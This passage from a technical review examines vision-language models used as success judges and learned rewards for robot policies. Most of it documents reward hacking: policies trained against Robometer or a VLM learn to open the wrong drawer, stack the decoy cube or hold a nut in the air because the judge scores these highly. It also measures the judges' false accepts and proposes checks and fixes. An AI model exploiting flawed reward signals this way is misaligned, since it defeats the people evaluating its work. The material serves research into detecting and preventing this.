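False accepts are more dangerous than false rejects in a check on proxy gaming. Navasardyan and colleagues found signs of a bias towards success in Gemma-4-31B's written reasoning. In one attempt, the robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. The model's reasoning raised the question of whether the toy was inside the drawer or just at it and left this unresolved, but the model still passed the attempt. It also passed an attempt in which some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, while two other cameras showed them on the table.

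These examples come from an informal inspection of one model. In a small numerical check on the source with only failures, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of the 30 failures in the main test and 13 in a rerun with more deterministic settings. Not every judge leans toward accepting failures. RoboFAC-7B correctly rejected all 30 failures from its own source, but it also rejected 28 of the 30 successes. A lab therefore needs to measure false accepts and false rejects separately for the judge it plans to use.

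Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its verdict was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Navasardyan and colleagues take this as evidence that more reasoning doesn't remove the bias. But Gemma may reason longer about attempts that are harder to judge. A better test would be to give it the same attempts with different reasoning limits.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained for robotics, can misjudge whether a robot opened a drawer. Lee and colleagues show two attempts that the model graded on a scale of 1 to 5. In one, the gripper slipped to the side of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it a 5. When asked to describe the video, the model wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box. In the other, the robot opened the drawer but got a 2, and the model's description ended with the gripper in front of the handle. Both descriptions were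 right about the surrounding objects but wrong about what the gripper did to the drawer.

### Specialists and their training data

All five specialists scored below the general models they were built from when Navasardyan and colleagues tested both with the same prompts and images.

| Specialist | Score | Base model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | InternVL3-8B | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 |
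| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.506 |

Guardian and FailSense are practically tied with their base models, but the other three lost between 4 and 9 points.

RoboFAC's published accuracy is 80.6%, which seems hard to square with a score near chance. The explanation is its published test set, which has 960 failures and only 244 successes. If RoboFAC catches every failure and passes 2 successes in 30, as it did on FailBench, its plain accuracy on that set would be

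(960 × 1 + 244 × 2/30) / 1,204 = 81.1%.

A program that always answered "failure" would get 79.7%.

RoboReward is harder to explain because it did better than its base model on its developers' benchmark. Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues had to create failures to train it on. They paired videos with new instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot was graded as partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and no success for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short while keeping the original instructions. A VLM then checked whether each proposed grade fit the video. The training set had about 45,000 examples, including natural failures from RoboArena.

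Training on these artificial failures greatly reduced the model's mean absolute error on the team's benchmark of 2,831 examples. This error is the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one on the five-point scale. The 4-billion-parameter version had an error of 0.845 with all the training data, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without either kind of artificial failure. On the RoboArena portion alone, the three errors were almost equal, at 0.806, 0.813 and 0.797. The artificial examples helped the model on other robots and scenes but did not improve its judgment of natural failures on RoboArena's robot.

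| Model | Mean error, whole benchmark | Mean error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.917 | 1.058 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Gemini 3 Flash has a larger error than RoboReward 8B here, yet it clearly beat RoboReward on FailBench. That error measures how far a judge's score is from the correct one, while FailBench measures whether the judge correctly accepts or rejects an attempt. If passing requires a 5, a judge that gives a 1 to an attempt that deserves a 3 is two levels off but correctly rejects it. A judge that gives every perfect attempt a 4 is only one level off each time but wrongly rejects them all. FailBench includes 100 recordings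 from RoboReward's benchmark, excluding those with a score of 4 as ambiguous. On these 100 recordings, Gemini 3 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.86, and RoboReward 8B and its base model both had 0.71.

The benchmark's labels may also favour GPT-5 mini, which may partly explain why it outscored the larger GPT-5. One person checked each example while looking at the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's explanation of it, and the team discarded the examples that the person rejected.

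Labs could argue that a judge only needs to work on the policy they want to check, and that they can fine-tune it on that policy's rollouts. Guardian's results give this some support. On the two FailBench sources from Guardian's own developers, it scored 0.74 and 0.85, while its base model scored 0.58 and 0.56. On the other eleven sources, Guardian averaged 0.60 and the base model 0.64. RoboJev likewise improved on a familiar robot but not in unfamiliar labs.

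Fine-tuning the judge on local recordings is a reasonable choice for a lab with a fixed robot and a few tasks. The lab still has to label the rollouts and set some aside for testing. It should also include failures that the initial policy rarely makes, such as opening the wrong drawer, since the judge can't learn much about a mistake that barely appears in its training data. After training a new policy, the lab needs fresh labels on that policy's rollouts.

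### Whether judges make the same mistakes

A second judge is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. Navasardyan and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges' errors as

overlap = (attempts both got wrong) / (attempts at least one got wrong).

The overlap score for two judges is 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes and 0 if they share none. The mean across all 78 pairs of judges was 0.28.

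Judges that made mistakes independently would often overlap less than this. If two such judges are each wrong on a quarter of attempts, both will be wrong on 6.25% of attempts and at least one on 43.75%, which gives an overlap of 0.14. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B are each wrong about a quarter of the time, and their overlap was 0.27, which means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 42% of the time.

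The highest overlap in mistakes, 0.82, was between RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, which both call nearly every attempt a failure and so reject the same successes. RoboFAC-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B had an overlap of only 0.04, although both were close to chance, because they have opposite biases. RoboFAC-7B's mistakes are nearly all rejected successes, so it shares almost none with a judge that mostly errs by accepting failures. A low overlap therefore doesn't prove that two judges would work well in combination.

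The published figures combine false accepts with false rejects, but the main concern when checking a learned reward is whether the judge passes the same failures that the reward scores highly. Measuring the overlap on failed rollouts alone would test this.

Combining judges helped only slightly. A majority vote of the three strongest judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single judge in that comparison, and the vote cost about three times as much. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored roughly 0.83. On the assembly recordings, the vote scored 0.55.

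Giving the judge a closer view helped about as much. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the area that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. They then cropped the fixed camera views to that rectangle and asked the same model for a verdict. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, raising mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.69 to 0.80, was in a simulated source with a wide view of the workspace. Accuracy on assembly rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

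Cropping an image could hide a failure that happens outside the crop. For example, a crop around the middle drawer might cut out the upper drawer that the robot actually opened. In FailBench's recordings of wrong objects and wrong placements, balanced accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.74 after cropping. This is weak evidence because only 14 verdicts changed, but a cautious lab could show the judge both the crop and the full image.

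### Newer judges and harder cases

Several of these judges are no longer current. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer versions have replaced Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 models in RoboReward's comparison. RoboReward 8B also no longer leads on its own benchmark, where Memmel and colleagues reported an average error of 0.63 with GPT-6 Astra. The figure of 0.77 describes the models in FailBench, and today's best models may do better.

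The survey of robot reward models by Liang and colleagues tests more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, has 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks. They use it to compare 27 evaluators, 19 of them specialized for robots.

Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed, attempted without success or undone. The team converted these marks into a score over time that falls when the robot loses progress. They built four sets of difficult cases from the labelled videos.

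- The robot makes the right motion without the right effect, such as pressing a switch that doesn't flip.
- The robot handles an object competently but breaks a condition in the instruction, for example by putting a product in the wrong basket.
- The robot achieves something and then loses it, as when it shelves a book and later knocks the shelf over.
- The camera doesn't show the evidence needed to judge the attempt.

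The best evaluators were fairly good at comparing finished attempts. In 28 tasks whose attempts ended at different levels of completion, the attempt that GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete 85% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 75% for the specialized Flora-Rewarder. TOPReward's rate was 38%, below the 44% expected from a random choice. Final scores also worked well for selecting fully complete attempts. Among the tenth of attempts that RoboReward 4B scored highest, 93% were fully complete, and for Robometer all of them were, compared with an expected 47% in a random selection.

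The first two sets resemble proxy gaming, because the robot makes plausible movements while the task fails. Liang and colleagues counted how often a failed attempt in these sets got a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B, two other specialized models. There were only 34 failed attempts, so 3% is a single attempt and the order of the best evaluators is uncertain, but the gap between the best and the worst is too large to be due to chance.

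### Why final scores are better than running scores

The same evaluators were much worse at tracking progress during a task. Liang and colleagues examined 17,381 one-second steps in which the true score changed, including 1,702 in which it fell. They queried the general-purpose models in two ways. In a "pair" query, the model saw two frames and had to judge whether the second was closer to completing the task. In a "sequence" query, it saw the whole video and had to give a completion score for every frame.

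| Evaluator | Query | Real falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Pair | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sequence | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pair | 33% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sequence | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Pair | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sequence | 20% | 69% |
| VLAC-Cut | Its own | 27% | 28% |
| Robometer | Its own | 26% | 18% |
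| RoboReward 4B | Its own | 4% | 21% |

The models found more setbacks with pair queries but also raised many more false alarms. Every evaluator in the table missed more than half of the falls.

One reason for the difference is that comparing finished attempts is much easier than scoring them step by step. If one robot shelved all the books and another shelved none, a judge can score both attempts too high throughout and still rank them correctly. A running score has to change when small events happen, such as a failed grasp or a dropped object. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse for this. Its output stayed the same on 73% of the steps, although it was one of the best at filtering finished attempts.

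Another reason is that many evaluators partly track elapsed time instead of progress. Liang and colleagues examined 131 attempts that included a setback or ended incomplete. The outputs of 17 of the 27 evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the true state of the task on most of these attempts.

Common summary measures can hide the problem because 90.2% of the steps are rises. One such measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported events that are real) with recall R (the share of real events that the evaluator reports):

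F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A program that always answers "rising" without looking at the video would have a precision of 0.902 and a recall of 1 for rises, which gives an F1 of 0.948. Its F1 for falls would be 0, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, would be 0.474. That is higher than the macro-F1 of nine of the 18 specialized evaluators that the team tested with one camera.

Placements at the wrong destination were especially hard to detect. The general-purpose models detected between 4% and 35% of the resulting falls in task progress with pair queries and at most 6% with sequence queries. In one attempt, the robot released a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full progress. These errors are harder to see on video than a dropped object because a neat placement looks like success unless the model checks the basket against the instruction.

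This seems to conflict with the informal finding from FailBench that judges mostly catch wrong-object failures. The results may differ because a FailBench judge gives one verdict on a finished attempt and can compare the final scene with the instruction, while a running score mostly reflects whether the latest movement looks helpful. A verdict at the end is therefore a safer check on a learned reward than adding up progress over the video, though separate questions about collisions are still useful.

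### When the camera misses the outcome

In one successful attempt, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which didn't show the robot putting the opener in the drawer. An arm blocking the camera, as in the earlier drawer example, could cause the same mistake.

Liang and colleagues compared good and poor views of the same attempts. Macro-F1 was lower on the poor views for 24 of the 26 evaluators they could test this way. On 22 videos with no visible evidence about the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported a rise on 55% to 99% of steps when given pair queries.

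However, the models could not decline to answer. The prompt for pair queries required them to choose either a rise or a fall, even when the evidence was ambiguous. The results show that forced answers are unreliable on such views, but not how well the models would recognize missing evidence if they could answer "can't tell". A lab can easily add that option, but it should then track how many rollouts are marked "can't tell" before and after training.

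Extra camera views can also help. With pair queries, GPT-6.1 Sol's macro-F1 rose from 0.635 with one camera to 0.727 with three. A single answer based on all the views together beat a majority vote over separate answers for each camera, so the model was combining evidence across views.

### What judge errors cost in training

Errors in a judge's scores do more harm when a policy learns from them. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of the policy trained with it. Their trials on a real robot fit this pattern, though they compared only two reward models. RoboReward 8B had a lower benchmark error than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and produced better policies on both tasks.

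*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what can go wrong. The team recorded 60 rollouts of a policy trained to imitate demonstrations on each of four real tasks. A VLM scored the progress in up to ten frames from each rollout, and the rollout's score was the mean of its three highest frame scores. The team duplicated the best-scoring rollouts in the training data, cut other promising ones off shortly after their peak, and discarded the low-scoring ones, then trained the policy to imitate the resulting data.

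They tried this with an ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B and with a version they had fine-tuned on recordings from 24 sources. Each figure below comes from 60 trials.

| Task | Before | After scoring by ordinary Qwen3-VL | After scoring by fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
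| Pull a tissue out of a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

With the ordinary model's scores, successes rose from 5 to 57 on the tissue task but fell from 28 to 11 on the drawer task and from 26 to 19 on the can task. The drop on the drawer task is too large to blame on luck in the trials, but the drop on the can task could be luck. The results don't show how much outcomes would vary if the team repeated the training.

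Wu and colleagues don't report which drawer rollouts the model misjudged. One reason for the errors may be that the score uses the three highest frames, so a rollout that looks promising for a moment and then fails can still score well. A gripper resting on a handle could be enough to earn a high score. If the policy then practised reaching for the handle without pulling, its success rate would fall.

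A few verdicts matter a lot on the tissue task because successes are rare. At a success rate of 8.3%, 60 rollouts contain about 5 successes and 55 failures, so a judge that accepted every success and 10% of the failures would select about as many failures as successes. The ordinary model evidently selected useful examples on this task, even though its scores were harmful on the drawer task.

An average error measured beforehand would not have predicted these results. On held-out frames, fine-tuning reduced the average error from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of exactly correct scores rose only from 13.1% to 13.9%. The labels used to measure this error were just the fraction of each video that had elapsed. Yet success on the drawer ended at 18% with one model and 62% with the other. A lab should therefore check a judge on the task it will be used for.

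Wu and colleagues also used several models as rewards for reinforcement learning in a simulator. The policy succeeded 55.6% of the time before this training and 60.7% after training on the simulator's own reward. It reached 58.9% with their fine-tuned model and 57.4% with Robometer, but fell to 53.4% with RoboReward 8B and 51.1% with TOPReward. They trained one policy per reward, so differences of a few points may not be reliable. Even so, RoboReward's poor result contrasts with its success on the real drawer, where Lee and colleagues had it grade each attempt once, at the end. Wu and colleagues asked it for a new score every ten steps.

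## What happens to a judge when a policy is trained against it

In one experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a simulated robot had to fit a nut onto a peg. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM, gave the policy a reward of 1 at every time step where the task looked complete. Over five training runs the reward rose, but the robot never completed the assembly.

The VLM tended to accept an attempt as soon as the robot had picked up the nut. It also rejected at least one attempt in which the nut was in place, so a policy could earn more by holding the nut in the air than by finishing. The VLM gave a verdict at every step, which made this easier to exploit. If an attempt lasts 100 steps and the VLM accepts it from step 21, the policy collects 80 rewards even if the nut never reaches the peg. In the paper's other experiments, the VLM gave one verdict at the end of each attempt. Some policies learned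 their tasks from those verdicts, but they usually succeeded far less often than policies trained on the simulator's reward.

When a policy is trained against a judge, the failures that the judge mistakes for successes become more common. A failure of this kind that occurs in one rollout in 50 barely lowers the judge's measured accuracy. But training can make it the policy's main behaviour if it is easier to produce than a success.

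A policy that is still exploring also produces scenes that look very different from expert recordings, and judges can be less accurate on these. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, asked a VLM whether a simulated robot had closed a faucet. The VLM judged every image correctly when the arm was positioned roughly as in the expert recordings. When the arm was somewhere quite different, the VLM accepted 20% of the successes and rejected 80% of the failures, a balanced accuracy of 0.50. This result comes from a single task.

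One remedy is to ask the VLM only about attempts that come close to a known success. A video model generates a successful attempt from the same starting scene, and a program compares each frame of the rollout with the end of that video. If no frame is similar enough, the success reward is 0 and the VLM isn't asked. Otherwise, the VLM judges the most similar frame. This method is better suited to training than to a final check, because it would reject successes that the policy reached in an unfamiliar way. It could also pass a rollout in which a drawer opened and then got knocked shut, because the VLM might see only the frame with the drawer open.

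### Rewriting the judge's instruction

The remedy in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, called Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites the instruction it receives.

1. A person supplies 3 to 10 successful demonstrations and labels the frames in which the task is complete.
2. A program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at different moments. Most clips stop before the task is complete, so they serve as failures.
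3. The VLM judges every clip with the current instruction.
4. A second VLM receives the error rates and some of the misjudged clips, and proposes a new instruction.
5. The program keeps the new instruction if it scores better, and repeats the process for 100 rounds.

The score is

(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes accepted).

The score puts nearly all the weight on avoiding false accepts. In a task where the robot moves a can, the VLM rejected 73.9% of the failures and accepted every success with the original instruction, scoring 0.749. With the best new instruction, it rejected every failure and accepted 68.8% of the successes, scoring 1.007. An instruction that made the VLM reject everything would score only slightly less, 1.000, and a search that finds such an instruction rarely goes on to find a better one. The method therefore runs ten separate searches and keeps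 the best result.

The new instructions describe objects by their appearance, such as "a gray circular object" for the nut, and list visible conditions for success and failure. One instruction describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM perceived it that way.

Policies learned much better with the new instructions. In one set of simulated tasks, success rates rose by up to 40%. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, after around 100 attempts, the policy was about 20% ahead of one trained with the original instruction and did as well as one trained on a hand-written success test. The real-robot result covers one task with three training runs per reward.

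However, the failures in the search are all unfinished parts of good demonstrations. None shows a robot moving the wrong can or appearing to grasp the right one without doing so. The training results suggest that accepting attempts too early was a large part of the problem in these tasks, but a judge with no false accepts on such clips could still accept failures that no demonstration contains.

### More open drawers, and more wrong ones

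Measuring success would reveal that the nut policy had failed. Luo and colleagues found a case that is harder to notice because the success rate also rises. They trained the drawer policy on several rewards and compared each result with the initial policy on the same 512 random seeds. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Training reward | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened, whatever the outcome |
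|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The ground-truth reward was the fraction of the required 54 mm that the middle drawer had opened by the end. Training on it raised successes at least as much as training on Robometer did, but left wrong-object failures almost unchanged. The task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same for both rewards, so the extra wrong-object failures with Robometer came from the learned reward.

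Wrong-object failures rose in all five runs trained on Robometer's reward, by 9.2 to 13.5 points, while the change in five runs trained on the ground-truth reward ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five separate them this completely, which gives a p-value of 2/252, or .008. Three more runs with each reward showed the same pattern.

The rise in success rate also overstates the benefit of training against Robometer for someone who wants only the middle drawer open. Over all eight runs, the success rate rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that increase (5.1 points) came from episodes in which the robot also opened the upper drawer. With the ground-truth reward, such episodes accounted for 3.7 of the 14.5 points gained.

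Robometer's published training recipe penalizes the policy for every step and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment, this test stopped 89% of attempts that failed by acting on the wrong object, at step 236 of 300 on average, and 73% of successful attempts, at step 295 on average. Opening the wrong drawer was therefore a quicker way to end the penalties than doing the task.

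Luo and colleagues also repeated the experiment with another drawer layout and an initial policy that had already been trained on both reward models. They compared rollouts with the same seed before and after training. Among failures other than wrong-object failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly turned attempts that had achieved little into attempts that opened a drawer, and the reward did little to favour the correct drawer.

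The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran policies trained in simulation on a real Franka Research 3 arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one.

| Policy | Successes in 120 trials | Wrong-object failures in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 13 | 10 |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 | 29 |
| Trained on ground truth | 24 | 12 |

Wrong-object failures were 14.2 percentage points more common in the policies trained on Robometer than in those trained on the ground truth (95% interval about 4 to 25). All three Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained on the ground truth. The difference in success rates is too small to distinguish from chance.

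### Why the wrong drawer gains

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalizes change. Suppose the algorithm maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ initial policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's mix of rollouts is from the initial policy's, and β sets the size of the penalty. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces a rollout τ, π(τ) its probability after training, and r(τ) its reward. At the best mix, moving a little probability from one rollout to another can't improve the total, so the quantity

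r(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)]

has to be the same for every rollout. Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each rollout keeps its initial probability multiplied by a weight that grows with its reward.

Adding up all the rollouts with the same outcome c, such as "opened the wrong drawer", gives that outcome's new probability:

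p(c) = p₀(c) × (mean of e^(r/β) for outcome c) / (mean of e^(r/β) for all rollouts).

Both means are over the initial policy's rollouts. When the penalty is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (mean reward for c − mean reward for all)/β].

So an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the mean for all rollouts, and less common if it is below.

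On the initial drawer policy's rollouts, Robometer's mean score was .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 overall. Since .61 is greater than .32, the rule predicts more wrong-object failures. The mean for successes was .64, which implies about .18 for the remaining failures. With β = 2, the approximation gives these changes:

| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
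| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 1 + .32/2 = 1.16 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 1 + .29/2 = 1.145 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | .18 | 1 − .14/2 = 0.93 | 64.0% |

Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures, but it scored both far higher than the many rollouts in which little happened. Training therefore made wrong-object failures more common as well as successes, and rollouts in which little happened became less common.

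The formula is an approximation because the training algorithm limited how far the policy moved in each update rather than applying exactly this penalty. To test it, Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 initial rollouts until their mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. In other cases, the formula predicts the size of the change less reliably. For one reward, starting from the second initial policy, it predicted a 27.7-point increase in successes, but training produced an increase of 15.5.

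When the penalty is small, the highest scores matter more than the averages. If β is 0.05, a rollout that scores .70 gets about four times (e^(.07/.05)) the weight of one that scores .63. Under the second initial policy, Robometer's mean scores were .70 for wrong-object failures and .63 for successes. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts in that experiment, 13 were wrong-object failures.

This can lead to the more familiar form of proxy gaming, in which the reward rises and success falls. Luo and colleagues saw it in a simpler setup, where the policy stayed fixed and training only chose among 24 preset noise sequences that steer its movements. In one run, Robometer's mean score rose from .30 to .79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. When training updated the full policy, starting from the second initial policy, wrong-object failures had risen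 by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Stopping early would have reduced these failures without preventing them, and would also have meant fewer successes.

### What the accuracy test missed

Robometer's AUROC of .850 on the initial policy's rollouts did not predict this, because it mostly reflects how well the model separates successes from idle attempts. The AUROC is computed over 37,312 pairs, each matching one of the 88 successes with one of the 424 failures.

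| Comparison | Pairs | AUROC | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and 72 wrong-object failures | 6,336 | .539 | 3,415 |
| Successes and 352 other failures | 30,976 | .914 | 28,312 |
| All | 37,312 | .850 | 31,727 |

Wrong-object failures account for only 17% of the pairs, so even if Robometer had scored every such failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.83 × .914 = .76. Across all rollouts from the experiment with the second initial policy, the AUROC was .372 against wrong-object failures, which is worse than chance, but .813 overall.

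Training a policy can also lower the overall AUROC without changing the judge. After training on Robometer, about 34% of failures involved the wrong object. If the AUROC against each kind of failure stayed the same, the overall AUROC would fall from .850 to about .785 only because these harder cases had become more common.

To find out why Robometer confused the drawers, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so the model does respond to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", it still gave higher scores to rollouts in which the middle drawer opened (.75 on average) than to those in which only the top one did (.60). RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but Luo and colleagues think reward models need harder examples, in which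 a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

### When two outcomes compete

The stacking task shows that the rule needs one refinement. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position. When it picked up the decoy, it usually did so instead of picking up the target, so making one kind of stack more common made the other less common. The useful comparison is therefore between the scores of wrong-object stacks and those of target stacks, rather than those of all rollouts.

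Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was, so Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase only when the decoy was in that position. They fixed their predictions for three arrangements before training.

With the target cube first and a nearly red decoy second, wrong-object stacks had a mean score of .67, compared with .55 for target stacks. Training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of rollouts, while training on a reward for stacking the right cube eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, training on Robometer also eliminated wrong-object stacks, although the reward model and the initial policy were the same.

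In the third arrangement, the target was first and the decoy was nearly red in half the rollouts and blue in the other half. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. Because the policy chose the same position for both decoys, the low scores for blue outweighed the high scores for near-red, and training again eliminated wrong-object stacks. Success reached at least 84% in both arrangements where wrong-object stacks disappeared.

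In the swapped arrangement, wrong-object stacks scored .52 on average and all rollouts .34, so comparing the two, as the rule for the drawer task does, would have wrongly predicted more wrong-object stacks. Before applying the rule, a researcher has to work out which outcomes replace each other, for example by swapping the objects and watching what the initial policy does.

### A check to run before training

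The rule gives a check that needs no training.

1. Run the initial policy, for example on 512 seeds.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward under test.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean of the rollouts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The check used 120 to 512 rollouts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can label the rollouts, and on a real robot a person can label them from video. The person has to record which object moved, because a pass-or-fail label wouldn't distinguish wrong-object failures from other failures.

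Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies. "Re-rendered" in the table refers to a modified reward they designed to fix the problem.

| Task and starting point | Reward | Mean score, wrong-object failures | Mean score, competing rollouts | Predicted to increase? | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer | .61 | .32 | Yes* | 14% → 25% |
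| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | .70 | .34 | Yes* | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, first policy | Re-rendered | .19 | .27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first | Robometer | .67 | .55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second | Robometer | .52 | .73 | No | 18% → 0% |
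| Stacking, two decoys | Robometer | .45 | .67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first | Re-rendered | .01 | .55 | No | 20% → 0% |

*Luo and colleagues made these two predictions after training and the other seven before it.

All nine predictions were correct when compared with training on the ground-truth reward. The small rise from 14% to 16% counts as correct because the ground-truth reward produced the same rise.

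The nine tests are not all independent. Four use the same 512 initial rollouts, and the team designed the re-rendered reward to pass. The stacking arrangements are the most convincing evidence, because the same reward model and initial policy led to opposite predictions and both came true. The simpler setup with 24 noise sequences adds support, since wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 training runs. Across 26 test conditions, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was .89, but the predictions used the reward gain each run had reached, so they were not pure forecasts.

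The check can estimate a mean score only for failures that the initial policy already produces, and more seeds only partly fix this. If an exploit doesn't appear in 512 rollouts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and training could make it common. Training can also create behaviour that the initial policy never shows. And someone has to define the failure in advance. Luo and colleagues knew to watch the upper drawer, but in a cluttered kitchen the robot could act on many wrong objects.

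The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and each policy performs a single task. The real-robot trials cover only the drawer, and no policy was trained on the robot itself. However, Luo and colleagues applied the check to real videos of the initial policy, where Robometer's mean score was .59 for wrong-object failures and .10 overall. So the check would have flagged the reward from real images too.

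### Removing the credit for the wrong object

Wrong-object failures score well because the video shows a drawer opening. The re-rendered reward removes the wrong drawer's movement from the frames. After each rollout, a program restores the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames and returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. In the drawer task, this resets the upper and lower drawers, while the robot and the middle drawer keep their saved positions. The program then renders the frames again, and Robometer scores them.

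If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm moving but no drawer opening. The mean score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, while the mean for successes fell only from .64 to .61. Training on this reward raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the ground truth. In the stacking arrangement that had gone from 20% to 69%, three runs ended with no wrong-object stacks and success rates of 80% to 83%. On the Franka arm, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 29 for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

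Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, made the policy worse.

This repair needs no success labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit saved states. It also hides side effects. If a robot knocked over a glass while opening the middle drawer, the program would stand the glass up again before scoring, so the accident would not lower the robot's score. People who care about such accidents would need to measure them separately.

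Luo and colleagues also trained a small classifier on simulator labels. Some of its training rollouts came from policies that had already been trained on learned rewards, so they included examples of the failures that such training tends to produce. Using the classifier as the reward to train the second initial policy raised successes by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score did no better, which suggests that Robometer added little to the classifier.

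### RoboReward in online training

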